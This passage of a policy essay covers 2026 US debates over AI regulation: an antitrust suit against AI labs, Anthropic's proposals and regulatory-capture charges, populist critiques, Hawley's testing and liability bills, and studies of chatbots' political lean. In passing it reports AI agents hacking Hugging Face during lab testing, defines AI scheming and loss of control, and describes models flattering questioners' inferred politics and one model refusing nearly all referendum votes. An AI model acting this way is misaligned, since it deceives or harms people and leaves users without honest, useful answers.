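The suit is narrower than that slogan. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They have a legal reason to leave out lobbying, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may petition the government even for laws that would hurt their competitors. Regulatory capture is therefore mostly legal, but a private agreement to restrict output usually is not. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove such an agreement, and four executives publicly praising an essay is weak evidence of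 one unless their companies then acted in matching ways.

The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also takes the danger seriously. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if society leaves safety to private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies. Amodei had anticipated the legal difficulty and written that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them. Sacks read this as a demand for special treatment, but it could equally be an attempt to avoid the kind of secret dealing that antitrust law exists to prevent.

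### Amodei's November proposal

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block a training run or a release. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he thought would be impractical and would let authoritarian states get ahead.

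Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially if they sell a single family of models. He argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses were building for themselves. VandeHei and Allen drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. They observed that businesses have nearly always fought limits on competition, so when these companies beg for limits, "maybe we should believe them".

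### What regulatory capture would predict

A company that wanted regulation to protect it from competition and lawsuits would probably ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and gave it protection in court if it complied. It would prefer a single regulator with a high bar for intervening, and it would want the costs to fall most heavily on its competitors.

Amodei's November proposal contradicts the prediction on state law and liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Following the law "should not protect AI companies from liability". Sacks had complained in September that the labs were bargaining for such protection. By November Amodei was publicly rejecting it, although he also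 rejected Sacks's view that liability could mostly suffice.

A draft bill that Anthropic wrote in private, and that Politico obtained in October, fits the prediction better. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. It would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite the bill.

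The draft supports a charge of self-interest, but hardly the one Sacks makes. He says the labs want rules so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply. A high threshold and a single regulator would reduce the burden on Anthropic and everyone else. It is difficult to accuse a company of seeking both heavier and lighter regulation through the same rule. The text Anthropic eventually lobbies for will be better evidence of its aims than a public essay, since a company gives up very little by praising strict rules in general.

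Sacks's point about fixed costs depends on who has to pay them, and legislators have often exempted small firms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on developers that have trained very large models and take in more than $500 million a year. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would require "large developers" to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Neither set of duties would apply to a business that adapts an existing model to handle its invoices. However, the House draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which is one of the features we would expect from regulatory capture.

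Exemptions resolve only part of the complaint. A startup that succeeds will one day cross the threshold, and a later legislature can lower it. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller open models, whose safeguards users can remove, and that worry is a reason to lower the threshold. Small firms also build on large companies' open models, so a rule that discouraged a large company from releasing one could hurt startups the law doesn't cover. Amodei supports tight controls on the export of advanced chips to China, where developers have produced many of the strongest open models. He defends the controls on security grounds, and many Republicans agree with him, but the controls would also handicap some of Anthropic's competitors.

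The behavior of the other labs does not fit well with a simple version of the theory, in which safety rules benefit large companies. OpenAI's Altman did ask the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models, and licensing is a textbook barrier to newcomers. But the following year OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest companies, all opposed a California safety bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for the bill to be weakened and then gave it lukewarm support.

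After Anthropic's share offering, critics pointed to the company's new wealth. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, called the offering the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear, rig the industry's rules and cast suspicion on open models. Wilcox doubted that Anthropic had reached a value of about $1.5 trillion just by out-innovating its rivals. But Congress had not passed the law Anthropic wanted, and VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that the calls for a slowdown had produced "no new laws", so federal rules cannot yet have made the company rich. Its reputation for safety may have helped it attract investors and customers, and it would keep that advantage even if Congress never acted.

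### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism is a movement that formed around Oxford in about 2010. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Many decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of both, and wealthy supporters have paid for much of the research and advocacy on that danger.

Strom (2026) argues against the movement in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, an article for the conservative site HotAir. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in 2022 and later went to prison for fraud. He had given heavily to Democrats and campaigned for regulation of his own industry, which Strom sees as the model for what Amodei is doing now. Strom says the groups that support AI regulation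 are "for all intents and purposes, a clan" of friends with the same finances and ideology, and that their independence is "entirely made up". Strom accepts that some of the fear about AI is "organic".

Anthropic does have financial and personal links to the effective altruism movement. The funding round led by Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money that Anthropic had raised by the spring of 2022, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on AI risk, had led the previous round. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic. People who check the labs have links to the movement too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, used to oversee AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's founders have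 also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so nonprofits that share their outlook may expect to benefit if the company's share price rises.

Bankman-Fried's investment is little guide to who owns Anthropic now, however. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its stake in 2024, and the share offering in November raised about 140 times as much as the 2022 round. Groups that share a creed also do not always share the same politics. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led a public campaign against Anthropic in November 2026, even though it has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and, by Strom's account, ought to be promoting Amodei's plans.

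The creed can explain why certain people started worrying about AI early and why they know one another. It is also a good reason to want some auditors from outside their circle. Amodei shares a premise with his critics. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and anyone who believes that has to care who those people are.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

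In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came out in favor of international limits on them. Critics noted that it was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the ozone layer was thinning regardless. DuPont's commercial interest was a reason to examine the limits it proposed, but establishing whether the danger existed required atmospheric measurements.

Both sides of the argument over AI have motives that give reason to doubt them. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI startups, and Andreessen's firm backs companies that make open models. Both men stand to gain from light regulation, but that does not make them wrong about fixed costs.

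Warnings from people without shares in a lab are harder to dismiss as marketing. Turing and Wiener had no AI industry to promote. In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, but so did Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. None of these people is completely disinterested, since professors can want attention and nonprofits have to please their donors. Still, their agreement shows that the fear did not start as marketing. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Evidence for that has to come from how the systems behave, as in the records of the Hugging Face attack.

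A company's motive matters most when outsiders cannot check what it says. If Anthropic reports that an unreleased model is alarming, the public has to take its word or send someone in to look. Motive also matters more in judging the remedy a company proposes than in judging its account of the danger, and critics on the left tend to question only the remedy. The summary of Noah (2026), *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, said Trump was "a fool" to say AI needed no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the labs might want a slowdown because they were burning through so much investment.

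### Distrust of Anthropic among safety advocates

David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Amodei has since postponed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by six weeks, which is a small sacrifice given the danger he describes.

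Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, endorses Amodei's positions on state law and liability but distrusts the strategy behind them. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and argues that Anthropic, by succeeding commercially while behaving responsibly, puts pressure on other labs to do the same. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and so leads others to do so too. He calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate".

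On November 18, the day before the share offering, this distrust became a public campaign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company courted investors with "safety branding" even as it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the campaign, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*).

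Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023. Many others, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious commercial reason to sign.

The statement's signers disagree about what should happen instead. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to accelerate it. Tim Estes chairs Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative policy group. Soares and Verdon can sign the same complaint about "self-serving regulation" because the statement leaves open whether the rules Anthropic wanted were too strict or too weak.

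## The populist view that the makers of AI must be restrained

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of *War Room*, agrees with Sacks that the big AI labs are trying to exploit alarm about their products. In September 2026, at a Washington conference where Bernie Sanders also spoke, Bannon said that AI executives wanted to "socialize all the risk with the American people", with bailouts if necessary, and "keep all the upside". Unlike Sacks, he sees this as a reason to involve the government.

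*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon would rather have Trump act alone than wait for Congress, because he expects legislation to be "enormously complicated and take a while". Action would then depend on Trump, who had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" the day before.

Bannon held AI's builders in contempt before the break-ins. In January 2025 he insisted that the billionaires at Trump's inauguration had come because Trump "broke them", and he was already calling Musk "evil" in a quarrel over visas for skilled foreign workers, as Inskeep (2025) reported in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*. That November, on his program, he mocked AI's "boy geniuses" as incompetent outside a narrow area of technology and said, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything" (Media Matters, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*, 2025). The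 charge of incompetence is closer to what safety researchers fear than the charge of bad ideology, because a well-meaning but incompetent builder can still lose control of a system.

The democratic argument for restraining AI developers does not depend on insulting them, and it would hold even if they were wise and generous. If AI could eliminate millions of jobs or endanger everyone, then how fast companies build it is a question about the country's future. The people now deciding it answer to investors, and voters cannot remove them.

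### The charge of transhumanism

Transhumanists want to use technology to surpass human nature, for example by joining minds to machines, redesigning genes or defeating death. Hawley attacked transhumanism in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the nationalist right. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) quotes him as saying that transhumanists want to overcome "common limits, common weaknesses, common lives", and that this "means replacing common people". Hawley linked transhumanism to eugenics. The link has some basis, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Hawley predicted "a caste system of a new and cruel type", with genetically modified people on top.

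He also gave a religious reason. Williamson, writing for Blaze Media, quotes him as saying that human limits "keep us free, because there's only one God". People who accept that none of them is a god have no grounds for ruling over one another, but an elite that believes it has risen above ordinary humanity may see no reason to treat everyone else as equals. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who helped organize the conference, called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity". Safety researchers use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but people could survive the loss of dignity that Bovard describes, and it could happen even if every machine followed its instructions.

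Another speaker denounced AI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". According to TechYes' *Maga tech right ai natcon*, he told Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, that the industry was full of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

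Musk did use that image in 2014, but to say he hoped people were not just a "biological boot loader". He later founded Neuralink, which puts computer implants into brains. Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir and backed Trump in 2016, hesitated in a 2025 interview when Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. So the charge has some truth, but it fits some of the right's own allies at least as well as it fits the liberals the speaker had in mind. There is also little basis for applying it to the thousands of engineers who have never expressed a view.

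Bovard's definition of transhumanism, as The American Conservative quotes it, is the belief that technology can raise human capacities "beyond current human limitations". That is broad enough that it could include a good hearing aid. The magazine also teased her for calling the ideology both boring and a threat from hell in the same speech.

### Workers, children and towns

Hawley's caste system has an economic side. In the same speech, he warned that machines would push aside truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals while "tech barons" gained wealth and influence, according to UnHerd (2025). This was a forecast, and previous machines have created work as well as destroying it. But OpenAI states its ambition openly in its 2018 charter, which defines the general AI it aims for as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

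The speaker who confronted Sankar went further, claiming that developers "explicitly want mass unemployment" and plan to pay people off with a basic income. Altman did help fund a study that gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month, but wanting to support people who lose their jobs does not mean wanting the job losses. At the conference, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, urged conservatives to learn from labor unions, which have long experience of dealing with new machines and which the right has usually treated as an obstacle.

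The case about children rests on harms that parents say have already happened. Several parents testified to the Senate in September 2025 about their children's use of chatbots, and the following month Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the GUARD Act. The bill would require AI companies to verify users' ages, ban them from offering AI companions to minors, and require those companions to disclose that they are not human, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The cosponsors listed in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots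 Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), also from his office, include Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Tom Cotton of Arkansas and the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch. No bill on superintelligence has matched that political range.

Communities near data centers have a complaint much like Bannon's about socialized risk. They live with the noise, the water use and the strain on the power grid, while a finished data center employs few people and sends its profits elsewhere. War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026) discussed a campaign against data centers in central Florida. Residents can refuse a data center, a power they lack over the AI models. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures in November.

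### Hawley's testing bill

Hawley has done more than any other populist to turn these complaints into legislation. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who failed to cooperate, or released a model without cooperating, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would have to start the program within 90 days and recommend a permanent oversight system within 360. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

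Much of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) could have come from a safety researcher. It defines superintelligence, "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers, and a "loss-of-control scenario". Its list of "adverse AI incidents" covers the worries of both researchers and populists, since it includes loss of control as well as the erosion of civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". It also requires the department to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

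The definition of loss of control, which includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", is far looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would cover both a chatbot that swears when its developer told it not to and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Despite its penalties, the bill is mainly a way to gather information. A developer must submit to the tests but could release a model even after a damning report. The ban applies only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, whereas the Hugging Face agents did their damage during OpenAI's own testing. The computing threshold could also miss a dangerous model that was trained very efficiently, and the Secretary of Energy could not change the threshold without a new act of Congress.

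Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored the bill in March 2026. Her seat on the Senate Commerce Committee might get it a hearing there, though industry opposition is likely, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action since the bill was introduced and referred to that committee on the same day. After the summer's break-ins, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill will expire with the current session on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

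### Hawley's liability bills

Hawley also wants to let people sue AI developers. He and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act at about the same time as the testing bill. The act would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A developer would be liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The bill's table of contents on Congress.wiki also lists a section on the liability of deployers, who put a model to use, and a requirement for foreign AI providers to register an agent.

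A newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with hacking. At a hearing on rogue AI on September 30, 2026, Hawley imagined an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and "the people who made it" should answer for the damage (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

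*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes the bill's terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage. A developer would face the same liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

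The bill is meant to close a real gap in the law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human culprits in mind. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, but under Hawley and Murphy's rule a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was testing that skill, so a case like this would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care to isolate them.

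Hawley and Sacks disagree less about product liability than their rhetoric suggests, but Hawley would add federal testing, criminal penalties and new rights to sue.

A right to sue can also be worth little if a company's terms of service send every complaint to private arbitration. In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from using such terms against children harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern, called a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "a right in name only" (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The bill's immediate target was the gaming platform Roblox, which says its legal position on arbitration does not indicate how safe the platform is. Durbin retires in January, so if neither this bill nor the AI LEAD Act passes before then, Hawley will need a new partner for both.

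Lawsuits are poorly suited to preventing loss of control because they come after the damage. The prospect of paying may make a company careful about harms it could survive, but it does much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or one that leaves nobody able to sue.

### Agreement and disagreement with safety researchers

In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The first condition addresses the researchers' main worry and the second addresses the populists', but either one rules out letting a private company build superintelligence on its own authority.

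The two groups disagree about how much safer AI would be if better people were in charge. When populists call developers apostates or traitors, they imply that loyal and devout ones would be less dangerous. This is true of some dangers, since honest developers are less likely to spy on users or sell a product they know harms children. But a devout engineer who trained the agent with the misplaced coin would have got the same result, so replacing the industry's transhumanists with religious believers would not fix that problem.

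Hawley and the researchers also disagree about what would count as success. A superintelligent system that did exactly what its owner wanted would resolve the researchers' main worry, but for Hawley it might be the worst outcome, because the owner could do without workers and would have little reason to listen to voters. In his religious argument, "We allow no man or class of men to rule over us," he goes further and objects even to rule by well-meaning people.

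Several prominent populists nevertheless accept both arguments. At the September conference, Sanders warned that AI more intelligent than people would "escape human control", and Bannon immediately praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Joe Allen's talk of "algorithmic immigrants" was about both billionaires and AI systems breaking out. Hawley's testing bill covered scheming and loss of control ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. Some religious leaders also accept both arguments. In May 2025 the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump that America should quickly build AI tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

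Their other measures do less to keep AI under control. A town that rejects a data center may only send it to the next county. Age checks on chatbots protect children but do nothing to contain an agent inside a lab. But a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide is behaving in a way its developer surely did not want, so the children's cases are also partly about control.

### China, growth and federal power

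The most common objection from the tech right and its allies in Congress is that restraint would help China. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said that "we must continue to innovate" and must not fall behind. In the same week as Bannon's speech, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development was impossible because "we will lose the race."

This is a serious objection to a unilateral halt, and it applies to Bannon, who told NPR that month why he wanted AI development to slow down (Inskeep, 2026). It has less force against a bill that lets a company release its model whatever the test finds. Hawley shares the hostility to China but would act on it differently. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would restrict what American developers may do to advance AI there (Steptoe, 2026). Other critics at the National Conservatism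 Conference questioned whether winning the race was worthwhile, and complained that Americans were being told to give up a happier future for their children to do so. Safety researchers would add that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control.

The objection about growth comes partly from libertarians. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's testing and liability bills would set back both American AI and the economy. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! accused him of treating the AI revolution as mostly "a transhumanist plot by Silicon Valley elites". Hawley's answer is that a larger economy is little comfort to a trucker who has lost his job if the gains belong to the owners of the machines. That is a fair reply to a forecast of total output, but stopping a technology is a wasteful way to share its benefits,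 and his testing and liability bills would not share them at all.

The third objection is federal overreach, which many conservatives would normally find the most natural. The testing bill would give a cabinet department access to the inner workings of the most powerful models and require it to draw up plans that might include taking the technology over. Sacks's fear of an Orwellian AI in the hands of the powerful applies at least as well to a government as to a company. The children's bills raise a smaller version of the problem, since a company cannot identify minors without checking adults too. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have borrowed from social media. Ambrose recommends transparency and better parental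 controls instead, and warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could leave companies with a patchwork of rules.

Hawley's liability bills partly meet this objection, because they leave much of the enforcement to injured people and juries and require no new agency. The testing bill meets it less well. Its seven-year limit helps, and nationalization is only one option the department might propose, but a conservative who remembers the fight over social media may ask what a future Democratic administration would do with the same powers.

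## Whether chatbots lean left, and what the federal neutrality rule requires

Much of the conservative case against AI safety rests on the belief that chatbots lean left. Researchers have tested this since ChatGPT was released, and most have found that leading models lean left when asked political questions without context. They disagree about how large the lean is, what causes it and how much of it appears in ordinary use. The disagreement about the cause matters most for safety measures, because many conservatives blame the companies' safety training.

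### Questionnaires and party positions

Most researchers test a chatbot's politics with a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, which Brookings gave to Grok and its rivals, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models this test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. All six scored left of center every time. On the 293 Pew questions that most divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75 to 82 percent of the time.

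Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence identifying the questioner as a conservative Republican. On a set of 500 partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from at least 70 percent in every model to between 14 and 43 percent. Identifying the questioner as a progressive Democrat made much less difference. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' favorite three times out of four. They seem to have treated the questioner as an academic or a pollster and adjusted their answers to match. A questionnaire therefore partly measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it appears to be talking to. Users who give no hint of their politics still get left-leaning answers, but conservatives who mention their politics may never see them.

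Questionnaires also force a choice. A model that has to agree or disagree with more regulation of corporations cannot reply that both sides have good arguments. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) instead gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 84 unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The model gave balanced answers to all the political ones. Tam suspects that forced choices produce some of the lean that other researchers report, though a single small model from 2024 is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Small models may also have little political lean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), researchers shuffled the answer options so that a model choosing by position would score near the center. The larger models still landed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, while scores near the center usually meant that a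 model was not responding consistently to the content.

Another method compares a model's answers with the positions of real parties, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the 38 statements in Germany's official voting guide to compare several open models with the parties in the Bundestag. All the models were left of center, by an average of 9 percent for the smallest and 22 percent for the largest. The newly elected Bundestag was 37 percent right of center on the same scale. In Denmark, *Researchers* (2026), from a team at the University of Copenhagen, placed popular chatbots at or left of the center. These results depend on the country, since an ordinary position in Denmark may be radical in Texas.

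The results may also depend on how concrete the question is. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with the left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or a no on each. Gemini nearly always refused. The other eight agreed most with parties of the center and center-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. The outcomes may also have been in the models' training data, since most of the referendums took place before developers finished training them. OpenAI's model picked the winning side 47 times.

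### What readers see

The conservative complaint is mainly about what users read, which neither method measures. In a study published in May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University measured this as perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in a model's answers.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. The researchers then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The participants compared answers head to head and made 180,126 judgments in all, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

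On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. Averaged across all respondents, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while OpenAI's had the strongest slant, four times as strong as Google's. The agreement between the parties is the study's best evidence that Republicans are not simply imagining the slant.

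Musk's company xAI came second, and both Democrats and Republicans placed its models well to the left. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run on models released by late summer 2025, in which Grok was the most left-leaning. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the developer-ideology frame, in which a model takes on its owner's beliefs. Grok should then have been the most conservative model in the study. Musk had the motive and the authority to move it to the right, and his company had tried.

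The researchers also tested whether telling the models to be neutral would reduce the slant. Without that instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life always has value, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral set out both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers saw less slant in the neutral answers and trusted them more, with the greatest change among Republicans. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above those that favored their own side.

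Readers may find a wrong answer neutral, or a correct answer slanted if they dislike it. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge a model's answers on vaccines. The study also doesn't show that anyone slanted a model on purpose. The researchers told Fox Business that they had not tried to assess the companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). Hall discloses paid advisory work on unrelated matters for Meta and the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm.

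### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the same researchers' questions to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

In a test reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. The social network Gab advertises its model, Arya, as "built with Christian values and conservative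 principles", yet Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not resemble how people use Claude.

The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* supports part of that objection. Its author repeated the test on two of the models with the newspaper's instructions and got similar results, then removed the instructions in stages. The author also dropped questions on which few people in either party hold the position the newspaper had assigned to them, such as whether America should conquer territory for its resources.

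| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" may have influenced the results, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

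With more room, the models usually mentioned both sides, though they did not necessarily treat them as equals. In the last row, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were scored as at least somewhat left of center overall, though only 10.5 percent were firmly so. For Claude, 15.8 percent were left of center. AI models did most of this scoring, and the author checked samples by hand. The Post's figure of 80 percent greatly exaggerates how one-sided ChatGPT is in a normal conversation, but when GPT-5.5 had room for only one argument, it nearly always gave the left's.

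### Where the lean comes from

The text that models learn from is one likely source of the lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of three open model families and used AI classifiers to sort it. Only about 5 percent of the documents from the first stage of training took a political side, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The models' positions on eight policy areas correlated strongly with those in their training text (0.88 on average). In OLMo, the one family with data from every stage, the lean already pointed the same way before post-training began. The correlation doesn't prove that different text would have produced a different model, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole lean to the people who write a company's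 rules.

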